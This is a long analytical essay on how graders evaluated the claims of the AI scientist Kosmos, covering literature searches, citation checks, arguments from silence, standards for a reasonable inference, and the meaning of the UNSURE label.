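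The search may also be less independent of Kosmos's citations than it seems. The instructions kept graders from following Kosmos's links, but graders could still find the same papers. A grader who searches for "ASPN-mimic peptide" has a good chance of finding the 2022 heart paper, which may well be where Kosmos got the phrase. If so, the grader is checking the original citation without knowing it.

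Searching with the claim's own words also favours papers that agree with the claim, because researchers who found the opposite will have described it in other terms. *Construction and analysis of heart failure diagnosis model based on random forest* cites a study of heart muscle cells in which asporin may have increased the phosphorylation of SMAD2 and SMAD3. *Relationship between asporin and extracellular matrix behavior*, a 2022 review, describes an experiment in which lowering asporin protected heart cells from death and scarring. According to the 2019 review *Multifaceted Roles of Asporin in Cancer*, asporin can promote cancer invasion by binding to SMAD2/3 as well as inhibit it by binding to TGF-β outside the cell.

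These results concern the natural protein, so they do not refute a claim about a peptide. But they give a grader good reason to doubt that the effect is the same in every tissue. A search for peptides that "attenuate" phosphorylation would probably miss them, and the rubric's instruction to "attempt to verify" the claim adds to the problem. Graders can fix this by also searching for the opposite claim, here that asporin raises SMAD2 phosphorylation, and then for the topic in neutral words.

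### How DEER checks citations

*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for deep research agents, which are AI systems that search the web and write long reports with citations. It takes the other approach and checks each claim in a report against the report's own sources.

The first step is to work out which source belongs to which claim, because writers don't repeat a citation after every sentence. For example, one report cites a source for the statement that certain solar cells have exceeded 45% efficiency. The next sentence attributes the increase to layers of different materials but has no citation. DEER traces that sentence back to the one before it and checks it against the same source. Han and colleagues examined claims that needed outside evidence and had a source somewhere in the report, and found that only 62.5% carried their own citation. Tracing the rest back raised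 the share that DEER could check to about 91%.

To test the protocol on people, Han and colleagues drew 100 of these claims at random. Two evaluators with a master's degree or similar experience in the subject independently decided whether the cited source clearly and directly contained the claim's core facts, such as its figures, definitions and causal links. They marked each claim Supported or Not Supported, or Error if the page would not open. They agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 (a measure that discounts agreement by chance), and settled their differences by discussion. The final labels were Supported for 82 claims, Not Supported for 5, and presumably Error for the other 13. Five unsupported claims are too few to show whether people can agree on when a claim is unsupported.

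High agreement is also easier to reach here than in the Kosmos scheme, because both evaluators answer a narrow question about the same document, while two Kosmos graders may read different papers. The standard is looser than it sounds. In Han and colleagues' worked example of a Supported claim, a report states that solar cells exceed 45% efficiency "in lab settings", and the source gives 46.2% under concentrated light. The claim omits the concentrated light, a condition that a strict match of scope would require.

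The two methods can give opposite results for the same claim:

| Situation | Citation check | Fresh search |
|---|---|---|
| The cited paper reports the finding, but later studies disagree | Supported | Fails, if the grader finds the later studies |
| The cited paper is irrelevant, but a good paper elsewhere reports the finding | Not Supported | SUPPORTED |
| Only one obscure paper reports the finding, and the report cites it | Supported | May fail, if the grader misses the paper |
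| The report gives no source | No check of the claim | The grader searches as usual |

The last row shows a gap in DEER. If a report claims that new solar panels can survive a Category 4 hurricane but gives no source for this anywhere, DEER never checks the claim. DEER separately rates the reliability of each source, so a journal counts for more than a personal blog. That helps with bad websites, but a finding in a respectable journal can still be wrong or out of date.

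Citation checks are useful partly because they find many failures. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025) had a language model compare claims in reports from four commercial systems with the sources they cited, and score each claim-source pair as full, partial or no support. The share of pairs with full support ranged from 55% to 71%. Some of the shortfall may come from scoring each citation separately. If two papers each support a different half of a claim, both pairs count as partial, even though the papers together support the whole claim.

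An evaluation of an AI scientist could reasonably use both methods. DEER's automated citation check costs about a dollar per thousand claims, so a team could check every citation in a report and have graders run fresh searches only on the claims that matter most. The team should publish the two results separately, because a broken citation and a false claim need different corrections. The graders' own references are worth checking in the same way. In the asporin example, a check would have shown within a few minutes that the evidence from heart tissue was missing.

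## What it means for the literature to refute a claim

The Kosmos paper defines a refuted literature claim in two ways. In the results section, Mitchener and colleagues write that graders chose REFUTED if their search "produced a different result". The rubric that graders received defines REFUTED as "NOT supported by the literature". A grader following the rubric can therefore mark a claim REFUTED after finding nothing, while the first definition requires finding something that conflicts with the claim.

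The rubrics also define REFUTED differently. A grader can mark a data analysis claim REFUTED only if their own analysis refutes it, so getting no result isn't enough. In the same report, a grader can mark a literature claim REFUTED because they found no paper on it.

### Four possible search results

| What the grader finds | Label under the results section | Label under the rubric |
|---|---|---|
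| Only support | SUPPORTED | SUPPORTED |
| Only contradiction | REFUTED | REFUTED |
| Both | Both definitions fit | The grader's judgement, or UNSURE if the literature is "completely inconclusive" |
| Neither | Neither definition fits | REFUTED if read literally, though UNSURE is defensible |

The definitions agree when all the evidence points one way. Both are hard to apply when papers conflict, and some other schemes give mixed evidence its own label. The definitions differ most in the last row, where the rubric lets a grader mark a claim REFUTED without any evidence against it.

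The team asked for a definite verdict on some UNSURE claims, which may have led graders to mark a few of them REFUTED. A grader who still found nothing would have had to choose between SUPPORTED and REFUTED, and only the definition of REFUTED fits that case.

Five of the 28 literature claims failed. Mitchener and colleagues don't report how many conflicted with published evidence and how many had no published evidence about them. For the one failed claim they published, about carnosine, the grader relied partly on a lack of evidence.

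### Results that only look like contradictions

Even a grader who insists on contrary evidence can see it where there is none, usually in a study that found "no significant difference". *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) explains the mistake. People call such a study "negative", as if it had shown that two treatments work equally well. Usually it has only failed to show a difference, often because it had too few patients.

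"Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial that compared the drug octreotide with sclerotherapy, an injection that seals off bleeding veins. A calculation had suggested that the trial needed 1,800 patients, but it had 100. With so few, it had only a 5% chance of producing a statistically significant result even if one treatment was better by a worthwhile margin. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. If an AI scientist claimed that octreotide works better, this trial would be no reason to mark the claim REFUTED.

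Counting studies makes the error worse. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, given after a heart attack, of which only five found a statistically significant effect. A grader who simply tallied the trials would have counted 19 against the drugs and five in favour. Together, however, the trials showed a highly significant 22% reduction in deaths. According to Altman and Bland, the lack of significance in most individual trials long delayed recognition of streptokinase's value.

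Halsey (2025) writes in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that many biologists still take a non-significant result as evidence of no effect, and recommends methods that can provide such evidence. In an equivalence test, for example, researchers choose the smallest effect that would matter and test whether their data rule out effects that large or larger. Larger studies reduce the problem but don't remove it. According to *Replication of null results*, a study with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect will still miss it one time in five.

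A grader can apply the same idea to a published study by checking whether its confidence interval excludes the claimed effect. If it does, the study contradicts the claim. If the interval includes both the claimed effect and no effect, the study doesn't settle whether the claim is true. The Kosmos data analysis rubric covers this case by listing insignificant results under UNSURE, but the literature rubric has no such instruction. A grader who analysed the octreotide data would therefore have reason to choose UNSURE, while one who read the published conclusion might well choose REFUTED.

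### The argument from silence

The harder case is a search that finds nothing either way. A grader who marks the claim REFUTED is relying on an argument from silence:

1. If the claim were true, someone would have published evidence for it.
2. If someone had published such evidence, the search would have found it.
3. The search found nothing.
4. So the claim is probably false.

A lack of published evidence is a good reason to reject a claim that would be a textbook fact if it were true. Suppose an AI scientist claims that aspirin turns the skin of one user in ten permanently blue. Millions of people take aspirin, and doctors write up side effects far rarer than that, so someone would certainly have published it. Reports would also be easy to find, because they would contain the words "aspirin", "skin" and probably "blue". A grader who searches and finds none can safely reject the claim.

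For a new finding, the publication premise usually fails. The last discovery in the Kosmos paper concerns the entorhinal cortex, the brain region where the tangles of Alzheimer's disease first appear. In data from ageing mice, Kosmos found that neurons there make less of the flippases, enzymes that keep a certain lipid on the inner side of the cell membrane. It proposed that the lipid then becomes exposed on the outside and prompts the brain's immune cells to remove the neuron. Earlier papers had established that the exposed lipid acts as this signal, but Mitchener and colleagues present its role in these ageing neurons as new, and write that the researchers who created the dataset had not identified it. If the mechanism was new, a grader searching beforehand would have found no paper proposing it, whether or not it was true. The team later saw a smaller decline in flippases in another group's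 mouse data.

The search premise is also weaker than it looks, because a paper may be inaccessible, badly indexed or worded in an unexpected way (*The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, 2026). *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* tested fact-checking programs on a set that included 85 claims that an atomic nucleus has a long-lived excited state with a particular half-life. Of these 85 claims, 77 are established physics, but 83 returned no papers when the researchers entered them as full sentences into the search engine Semantic Scholar. The researchers then switched to a shorter query with the name of the nucleus and "isomer half-life".

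Historians have long faced the same problem when a chronicle doesn't mention an event. *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus* (Duncan, 2012) sets out conditions, collected by John Lange in 1966, for treating such an omission as evidence that the event didn't happen. The chronicler must have meant to list every event of that kind, and must have been unable to overlook this one. Few scientific papers meet the first condition, but some databases come close. The NASA Exoplanet Archive gives every candidate planet a status, so if a named object is missing from it, there is strong reason to doubt a claim that the object is a confirmed planet. There is no comparable list of everything that flippases do.

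### How far silence should lower confidence

*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) explains when a lack of evidence for a claim counts as evidence against it. Someone must have searched, and the search must have been more likely to find support for the claim if it is true than if it is false. For example, a lack of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is evidence that no bear has visited, but not if a friend in the cabin likes to cover up tracks, because then there would be none whether or not a bear had visited.

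When these conditions hold, silence always lowers the probability of the claim. The size of the drop follows from Bayes' theorem:

P(true | silence) = P(true) × P(silence | true) ÷ [P(true) × P(silence | true) + P(false) × P(silence | false)]

Suppose the grader starts with a 50% probability that a claim is true. For familiar subjects, a search might find apparent support for 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, since some papers are wrong and graders misread others. It would then find no support for 10% of true claims and 90% of false ones. If the search finds no support for this claim, the probability that it is true falls to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.45), or 10%, so the claim is probably false.

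For new findings, the search might find support for only 15% of true claims and 5% of false ones. If it finds no support, the probability that the claim is true falls from 50% to 0.425 ÷ (0.425 + 0.475), or about 47%, so the grader has learned almost nothing.

| | Familiar subject | New finding |
|---|---|---|
| Search finds support if the claim is true | 90% | 15% |
| Search finds support if the claim is false | 10% | 5% |
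| Probability after silence, starting from 50% | 10% | 47% |
| Probability after silence, starting from 80% | 31% | 78% |

The last row applies if the AI scientist is usually right. In that case, if a grader marked a new finding REFUTED whenever the search found nothing about it, 78% of the rejected claims would be true. A search that finds support for a new finding is more informative than one that doesn't, and raises the probability that the claim is true from 50% to 75%.

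These percentages are invented, and Duncan objects that Bayes' theorem can't produce numbers unless someone supplies them. In his view, the argument therefore rests on an expert's judgement of how strongly a lack of support counts against a claim. That is often true, but a team can measure some of the numbers it needs by running its search on claims already known to be true or false. As a rough example, the full-sentence search returned papers for only two of the 85 nuclear physics claims, so it found support for at most two of the 77 true ones. Even if that search never found support for a false claim, finding no support for a claim would lower its probability only from 50% to about 49%.

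In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer argues that missing evidence can be useful even when it is less informative than this. Scientists who study the distant past argue from missing evidence even though they rarely expect to find any, and Brewer defends the practice because it leads them to investigate related hypotheses. Similarly, an empty search gives a grader good reason to keep looking and to ask whether anyone has ever made the measurement that would settle the claim, but it doesn't justify a grade of REFUTED.

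### The penalty on new findings

An AI scientist is supposed to find things that nobody has published. If graders mark a claim REFUTED just because the literature doesn't address it, they will penalize the AI scientist for finding something new.

With the same invented percentages, a system that makes only true claims about new findings scores 15%, because a literature search finds support for 15% of them. A second system writes about familiar subjects and is wrong half the time. The search finds support for 90% of its true claims and 10% of its false ones, so it scores 50%, more than three times as much as the system that is always right. Training an AI scientist on this score would teach it to repeat what is already published.

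The Kosmos team avoided most of this problem by grading new results from a dataset under the data analysis rubric. The risk remains when a sentence starts from published work and adds a detail of Kosmos's own, because the graders may search for a paper that doesn't exist. The risk would be much greater for an AI scientist that works only from the literature, because the graders would have no dataset to check its claims against.

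Elsewhere in the paper, a lack of earlier work counts in Kosmos's favour. Academic collaborators rated its valuable findings for novelty, with the top grade for a "completely novel insight with little precedent". Mitchener and colleagues also present it as an achievement that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had used one of Kosmos's methods to study molecular events along a cell's timeline. A literature grader who applied the rubric literally would have to mark a claim with equally little precedent REFUTED.

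### Claims about what is already known

The Kosmos literature rubric is defensible because it was for claims that came from the scientific literature, and Kosmos cites a paper for each of them. A system that presents a statement as established when no paper reports it has made a mistake, even if the statement later turns out to be true.

The reply works because it removes the weakest premise, that a true claim would have been published. "Carnosine protects the cell membrane" could be true without anyone having noticed, but adding "Studies have shown that" makes it a claim about publications, which can't be true unless the studies exist. For this second kind of claim, the grader only has to assume that the search was good enough to find the studies.

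Kosmos graders couldn't see the papers that Kosmos cited, so they were in a poor position to know whether those papers supported its claims. If an independent search finds nothing, the grader should open the citation before choosing REFUTED. Reading one paper takes little time and can keep the grader from refuting a claim that the paper supports. If the cited paper doesn't report the finding either, the grader can fairly fault the claim.

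AI scientists sometimes claim that earlier work has not done something, to show that their own work is new. If such a claim is true, the grader should expect to find no paper that contradicts it. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes an example from a report on neural networks that solve physics equations, in which the AI scientist claimed that earlier work had not separately tested whether one component was sufficient. The checkers had abstracts for four related works, but an abstract can describe a method without mentioning every test. Both the automated and the human check labelled the claim unverifiable.

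Applied literally, the Kosmos rubric works badly for claims that nobody has tested a particular component. Hardly any paper will state this, so the grader will find no explicit support and could mark the claim REFUTED, even though only a paper containing the test would refute it.

### Counting silence as refutation on purpose

The October 2026 study with the nuclear physics claims, by Lun Ai, Yu-Heng Wu and colleagues, tests programs that judge claims against the literature as a whole. The programs should answer REFUTE if the papers they retrieve contradict the claim or, by design, if a thorough search finds nothing to substantiate it. They should answer UNCERTAIN if relevant evidence exists but doesn't settle the question.

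Ai, Wu and colleagues justify grading a claim without evidence as REFUTE by the burden of proof. Nobody has to accept a claim until the evidence establishes it, so a claim without evidence gets the same grade as one with evidence against it. They state that REFUTE means there are no grounds to accept the claim, not that the claim is false. This is reasonable for someone deciding what goes into a reference database, where an interaction between two proteins should be left out if no experiment has shown it, whatever the reason for the lack of evidence.

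Their analogy with significance testing is less convincing. A researcher keeps the null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect, until the evidence is strong enough to reject it. But failing to reject the null hypothesis does not refute the alternative, which is what Altman and Bland warned about. The analogy would justify a label such as NOT ESTABLISHED. Most people who read REFUTED next to a claim will conclude that it is false, and few will look up the definition in an appendix.

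A lot also depends on how thorough the search is. Ai, Wu and colleagues found that language models given only one or five abstracts chose REFUTE too often, because they treated missing support as evidence against the claim. Their dataset isn't much help in judging how well a thorough search would do, because most of its REFUTE claims are ones that experts had specific reasons to reject, such as reports of planets that turned out to be false positives.

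*LLMpedia* (2026) checks encyclopedia articles generated from a language model's own knowledge. The checking model may answer "refuted" only if the evidence contains a statement incompatible with the claim, such as a founding date of 1920 where the claim gives 1850. If the evidence doesn't mention the subject, the model must answer "insufficient". According to the paper, a checker without this rule confuses gaps in the evidence with errors in the article, and so reports too many claims as false.

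The *LLMpedia* rule is better for AI scientists. A scientist who reads that published evidence contradicts a claim will probably drop it, but may want to run the experiment if nobody has published on it. Using a single label for both cases hides which claims are worth testing.

### Recording an empty search

Graders could also say more precisely what they failed to find. *Glycyrrhizic Acid Class Compounds in Immune Checkpoint Inhibitor Therapy*, a 2026 review of compounds related to one in liquorice root, separates three kinds of negative statement:

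- **Not identified by the search.** This is the only negative statement that a search alone can justify. It comes with a date, and one overlooked paper from before that date would prove it wrong.
- **Not reported in a particular study.** Anyone can check this by reading the study.
- **Testable but not yet tested.** The measurement is possible, but nobody has made it.

A grader who finds nothing could say so in the explanation and list the databases, the search terms and the date. This takes a minute or two and lets someone else judge whether the search was good enough for the lack of results to count as evidence.

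If the form offers only SUPPORTED, REFUTED and UNSURE, it is best to choose REFUTED when there is real evidence against the claim. REFUTED is also fair when the report presents something as established, the cited paper doesn't show it, and a thorough search finds no other source. Other claims that the literature doesn't address should get UNSURE. Kosmos's idea about flippases would get UNSURE, and the grader could then pass it to someone with the mouse data.

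## When an interpretation counts as a logically reasonable inference

When Kosmos concludes that cold set off a protective response in the mice, the grader has no number to reproduce and so has to judge whether the results justify the conclusion.

Under the interpretation rubric, a claim is SUPPORTED if it is "a logically reasonable inference given the report and context", and REFUTED if it is not. UNSURE is for claims that are ambiguous, lack key information or can't be evaluated. Graders don't analyze data. They assume that a short summary of the results, called the *given context*, is correct.

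Under this rubric, a true claim can still get the label REFUTED, because the grader only needs to find that the results don't justify it. The rubric also describes the task as deciding whether the claim is a "scientifically accurate interpretation", which is a different test, since a reasonable inference can turn out to be wrong. The label definitions mention only reasonable inference, and the rubric doesn't explain what makes an inference reasonable.

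### Four standards for an inference

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) describes three main types of inference, each of which could serve as a grader's standard. A fourth possible standard is mere compatibility with the results.

- **The conclusion follows necessarily.** If the results are right, it cannot be false.
- **The results make it probable.** If most people in Chelsea are rich and John lives there, he is probably rich, though he could be an exception.
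- **It is the best available explanation.** Two nineteenth-century astronomers proposed an unseen planet because it explained the odd orbit of Uranus better than a failure of Newton's theory would. Observers soon found Neptune.
- **It is compatible with the results.** Nothing in them rules it out.

The label can depend on which standard the grader uses. In an invented example, mice that eat a plant extract for eight weeks end up 12% lighter than mice on the same food without it. The AI scientist concludes that they weighed less because the extract made them eat less, but nobody measured how much they ate. A grader who knows the field gives this explanation a probability of 45%, poorer absorption of fat 30%, and burning more energy 25%.

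| Standard | Does the conclusion meet it? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Follows necessarily | No, because there are other explanations | REFUTED |
| Probable | No, because 45% is less than half | REFUTED |
| Best available explanation | Yes, because no rival is as likely | SUPPORTED |
| Compatible with the results | Yes | SUPPORTED |

The label also depends on what else the grader knows. If the report added that the treated mice ate 12% less, the conclusion would probably pass the test of probability as well. If it added that both groups ate the same amount, the conclusion would fail all four tests. New information can make a reasonable inference unreasonable without showing that any of the original results were wrong, so the person who writes the given context has a lot of influence over the verdict.

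Requiring only that an interpretation be compatible with the evidence is too weak a standard. *Ordinal Common-sense Inference* (2016) gives the example of a person flipping a coin. The coin could plausibly come up heads, but no reader should infer that it does. A grader who required only compatibility would have to mark both "heads" and "tails" SUPPORTED. Requiring that the interpretation follow necessarily from the evidence is too strict, because almost no scientific explanation would pass.

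Researchers in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, have had the same difficulty. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) describes an early dataset whose annotators were to accept a sentence only if the text fully entailed it "in principle", but also to accept inferences that were "very probable (but not completely certain)". Critics objected that this was no longer entailment as linguists define it.

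A looser standard can still work if annotators understand it the same way. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) had six experts judge whether a sentence could be "reasonably inferred" from unstated but shared context. For 94% of these implied inferences, at least two of three annotators chose the expected label. The annotators had a written definition and examples. Kosmos graders had neither for "reasonable", and they needed specialist background knowledge, which varies more from person to person.

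### The temperature claim

In the published example of a SUPPORTED interpretation, the given context was that cooling uniquely raised betaine and carnosine in the mouse brains and made the two molecules strongly coupled. Kosmos concluded that this coupling indicated "a temperature-dependent metabolic program" and was not just an effect of activating the neurons. This argument depends on how the experiment separated the effects of cooling from those of activating the neurons.

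| Group | Neurons activated | Room temperature | Body temperature | Strong coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | About 22 °C | Normal | No |
| Cooled | Yes | About 22 °C | Low | Yes |
| Warm | Yes | 36 °C | Normal | No |

The grader reasoned that the cooled and warm groups had received the same activation, so activation could not explain a difference between them. The main remaining difference was temperature, so it was reasonable to connect the coupling with temperature.

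One part of this conclusion, that activation alone doesn't produce the coupling, follows necessarily, because otherwise the warm group would show it too. The rest is an inference to the best explanation. The warm mice were in a much hotter room, and the heat could have disrupted the coupling in some way other than by keeping their bodies warm. The control group doesn't rule this out, because those mice had neither the activation nor the hot room. This explanation is less natural, though, so the grader was right not to reject the claim because of it.

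The grader was more generous about the word "program", which suggests that the body coordinates the change. In the explanation, the grader concluded only that the coupling indicates "temperature-dependent metabolism", a weaker claim than Kosmos made. A stricter grader could have objected that two molecules rising together don't establish a program.

### The membrane lipid claim

The published example of a REFUTED interpretation comes from the same experiment. Cold stiffens cell membranes, and polyunsaturated fats help keep them fluid. Kosmos had measured the proportion of one class of membrane lipids that contained these fats. The average was 0.3100 in the cooled group, 0.2999 in the warm group and 0.3063 in the control group. The cooled and warm groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the controls.

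Kosmos called this a "modest yet coherent shift" and concluded that it pointed to a change in the membrane's composition, rather than wholesale turnover of its lipids, as an adaptation to cold. It added that the change could help preserve the membrane and supply raw material for protective molecules.

The grader's strongest objection was that the control group fell between the cooled and warm groups. The cooled group was 0.37 percentage points above the controls, and the warm group was 0.64 points below them, so almost two thirds of the difference that Kosmos attributed to cold came from the warm mice. If cold had caused the shift, the cooled group should have differed clearly from both other groups, as it did in the temperature claim.

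The grader also doubted that a difference of one percentage point was large enough to matter, since other changes in the membrane could have cancelled it out. Only some polyunsaturated fats are good sources of the protective molecules, and the context did not give separate figures for each type.

The grader did not mention another problem. Kosmos ruled out wholesale turnover, but a single measurement of composition can't show how fast a membrane is replacing its lipids. Mitchener and colleagues make the same criticism of this run's conclusion about how the brain makes nucleotides. They point out that the dataset contained only steady levels of each molecule, not the measurements over time that would show which pathways were active.

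REFUTED fits the rubric better than UNSURE for this claim. The claim was clear enough, but the results did not provide enough evidence to justify it, and an inference from insufficient evidence is not reasonable. The grader's explanation is very close to the rubric's wording for UNSURE, which covers claims that are "missing key information". The grader wrote that the part about protective molecules was "not possible to evaluate" and ended with, "We just don't have enough information."

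Another grader could easily have given the same explanation and chosen UNSURE. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in natural language inference, where the labels are entailment, contradiction and neutral. In one example, two annotators both reasoned that the text did not mention something, but one chose neutral and the other contradiction. Across three datasets, most explanations of this kind accompanied a neutral label. The Kosmos rubric has no neutral label, so a grader has to mark an open question either REFUTED or UNSURE.

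The two published verdicts give some idea of the standard the graders used. A grader who required a conclusion to follow necessarily from the evidence would have rejected the temperature claim, and one who required only that it be compatible with the evidence would have accepted the lipid claim. Both verdicts are consistent with requiring a conclusion to be probable or to be the best explanation. Two examples can't show which of these the graders required, or whether they all used the same standard.

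### Assuming the context is correct

*Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today* discusses a widely used test of arguments, in which the premises must be acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient for it. Graders using the Kosmos rubric must assume that the context is correct, so they don't judge acceptability, only whether the results are relevant to the conclusion and sufficient for it.

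This separates bad reasoning from bad data, so the developers know which to fix, and a single data error doesn't count against every interpretation that depends on it. It also settles a question on which experts differ. Gomez and colleagues found that when two physicists graded the claims of HERA, the agent that measures quantum devices, one lowered grades for poor data before considering the reasoning, while the other graded the reasoning.

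The drawback is that a sound inference from a false result is graded SUPPORTED. Suppose drug A halved the rate at which cells divided, but an AI scientist swapped the labels on the two sets of cells and reported that the drug doubled it.

| Claim in the report | Type | Correct? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells given drug A divided twice as fast as untreated cells | Data analysis | No | REFUTED |
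| Drug A speeds up the division of these cells | Interpretation | No | SUPPORTED |
| Drug A is likely to make tumours of this type grow faster | Interpretation | No | SUPPORTED |

The report scores 67% even though none of its claims are correct. It could also score 100%, because Kosmos graders received a random sample of claims, which might leave out the claim about the data. A doctor who trusted the two SUPPORTED labels would avoid a drug that might help.

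The grader should check the results behind an interpretation first, and mark the interpretation SUPPORTED only if those results pass and the inference from them is reasonable. *ScientistOne* (2026) similarly requires a research paper's conclusions to derive from claims that trace back to recorded evidence. If the reasoning is sound but a premise is false, the grader should record that instead of marking the interpretation REFUTED, because the conclusion could still be true for other reasons.

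This would take more work, since someone would have to reanalyse the data behind every interpretation in the sample. It would also lower the score. If each interpretation rested on one data analysis claim, and errors in data and reasoning were independent, about 50% of interpretations (0.855 × 0.579) would pass both checks, instead of 57.9%.

This concern arises in the published examples. Kosmos mixed up values for some of the mice when it correlated carnosine with the same lipid proportion in the warm group. Swapping values only within that group would not change the average of 0.2999, but including values from another group would make it wrong, and the lipid claim would then rest on a difference that might not exist. Graders using the interpretation rubric have no way to find out which kind of error occurred.

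The temperature claim also depends on the premise that only the cooled mice showed the coupling, which is worth checking. The correlation between betaine and carnosine was 0.910, almost certainly calculated from the six cooled mice. With so few animals, correlations vary a lot by chance. By Fisher's approximate test for comparing two correlations, the correlation in the five warm mice would have to be below about −0.26 for the two groups to differ significantly. The grader received a summary that described the effect as unique to the cold but gave no figure for the warm mice.

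A summary can also contain interpretation. The context for the lipid claim already described the shift as "consistent with a strategic adaptation" to low temperature, so a grader who took the instruction literally would have had to accept part of the interpretation before judging it. The grader sensibly ignored the phrase, but it would be better to limit the summary to the experiment's design and numbers.

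An entirely correct summary can still mislead. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) had AI agents analyse a simulated particle detector to see whether light arrival times could distinguish muons from electrons. Three of the five agents with open-ended instructions measured the share of light that arrived in roughly the first quarter of each event. In Eulig's reported data, this share at a distance of 10 metres was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. The agents concluded that electrons produce a sharper initial burst.

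The interpretation had the physics backwards. Electron events contain many more photons, and a few late ones lengthen the event, so most of the light falls in its first quarter. The share of light arriving in the first nanosecond was 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons, so muons produced the sharper burst. A grader who saw only the correct figures of 0.92 and 0.69 would have had good reason to choose SUPPORTED. The grader could find the mistake only by analyzing the data further, which the Kosmos rubric forbids.

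### Why interpretations scored lowest

Graders accepted 57.9% of interpretations, a far lower share than for the other two types of claim. Mitchener and colleagues offer two explanations: overly strong claims, and confusing statistical significance with scientific value.

Overstatement is a convincing explanation because the rubric penalizes it directly. Evidence from other systems also supports this explanation. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) found that papers by another AI scientist described findings that were not evident from their own figures. In 7 of 28 runs in Eulig's study, the agents' result held up, but they explained it in a way that their own data contradicted or generalized it beyond the conditions they had tested.

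The explanation about scientific value fits less well, because value isn't one of the rubric's criteria. A trivial conclusion that follows from the results should be graded SUPPORTED. Confusing statistical significance with scientific value would lower the score only when Kosmos treats a small but significant difference as if it must have a biological purpose. It did that with the lipids, but Mitchener and colleagues don't report how many of the other failed interpretations had the same fault.

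Interpretations would probably score lower than plain results for any AI scientist. *StatefulDiscovery* (Chen, Liu and Yang, 2026) defines overinterpretation as a claim that is stronger than the scope of its analyses allows. In its example, a reading study, the measurements directly show that dyslexic readers were slower. Inferring that having a different native language makes the difficulty worse would be unjustified unless the groups had done comparable tasks.

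Chen and colleagues used a language model to score claims from 1 to 5 both for how well the evidence supported them and for how much they added to understanding. The system that scored highest for support (4.78) scored only 1.44 for added understanding, and most of its claims were simple associations or summaries. When the team had their own agent organize its work around competing hypotheses, added understanding rose from 2.63 to 3.23, while support fell from 3.52 to 3.18. An AI scientist could therefore raise its score under the Kosmos rubric by interpreting less, which would make its reports less useful.

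The vague standard could also explain some of the gap. Vagueness alone might push scores up or down, but the rubric's label definitions favour REFUTED. Under the data analysis rubric, an unclear or insignificant result is a reason to choose UNSURE. An interpretation, however, is REFUTED if it is not a reasonable inference, so a grader may treat weak evidence as a failure for an interpretation but not for a data claim.

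With only 19 interpretations, a few verdicts change the score a lot. More lenient graders who accepted three more would have raised it to 74%, and stricter graders who rejected three more would have lowered it to 42%. About five of the eight failed interpretations would have had to pass, though, for the score to match that of the data analysis claims. That is possible if many of them resembled the lipid claim and the graders required only that an interpretation be compatible with the data, but few scientists would defend that standard. Kosmos probably does overclaim, and under this rubric the problem looks somewhat larger or smaller depending on who is grading.

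Two groups of graders could help settle this by labeling the same interpretations, with one group told to require a probable conclusion and the other to accept the best explanation. Asking graders how confident they are would be a poor substitute, because they can be confident and still disagree. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) had five annotators judge whether each of 225 statements followed from a short text. When the annotators split three to two, their average confidence was still 4.7 out of 6, compared with 5.4 when they all agreed.

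More context would not necessarily produce agreement either. Riedler and colleagues also showed the same annotators the photograph that each text described, which often contained details missing from the text. Disagreement fell for 63 statements but rose for 85, with no clear change overall.

### A clearer standard

A better rubric could define a reasonable inference as one that is more likely true than not, given the results, and that explains them better than any rival the grader can think of. The first condition is needed because the best explanation anyone has considered may still be poor, a problem philosophers call "the best of a bad lot". Under this definition, the temperature claim would still pass. The lipid claim would still fail, and so would the plant extract claim, because its probability is only 45%.

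Graders should also write down the strongest rival explanation before they choose a label. For the lipid claim, the rival would be that the warm mice had changed or that the groups differed by chance. This takes a few minutes and lets a second grader see whether the two disagree about the standard or one of them missed an explanation.

Overclaiming deserves its own label. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) used a prompt for checking computer science papers. The prompt defines a claim as "overstated" if the results support only a weaker or narrower version and "contradicted" if they show that it is false, and it has another label for explanations that the results neither confirm nor refute. Under the Kosmos rubric, all three kinds of claim could be graded REFUTED, although an overstated claim often needs only a change of wording.

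AI scientists could avoid much of the problem by stating how strong each conclusion is. In their guide for HERA, Gomez and colleagues require it to rate every conclusion as decisive, strong, weak, consistent-with or uninformative, and forbid it to rely on words such as "suggests" and "indicates" to convey the strength of a claim. Kosmos could have written that the lipid proportion was about one percentage point higher in cooled mice than in warm ones, that this was consistent with an adaptation to cold, and that neither group differed significantly from the controls. A grader could have marked that SUPPORTED under any of the four standards.

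## What UNSURE covers, and when graders choose it

UNSURE has the least consistent meaning of the three labels. The Kosmos rubrics list six reasons for choosing it, some about the grader, some about the evidence, and some about the claim.

| Reason for UNSURE | Rubric | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| The grader doesn't know how to do the analysis | Data analysis | The grader |
| The results are unclear or insignificant | Data analysis | The evidence |
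| The literature is completely inconclusive | Literature | The evidence |
| The claim is ambiguous | All three | The claim |
| Key information is missing | Data analysis, interpretation | The claim, or the evidence |
| The claim can't be evaluated | Literature, interpretation | Any of them |

The reason a grader chose UNSURE determines what to do next. If the grader doesn't know the method, a colleague who does can do the analysis. If there are too few data, the colleague will get stuck too, and only new measurements would help. If the claim is ambiguous, it needs rewriting before anyone grades it.

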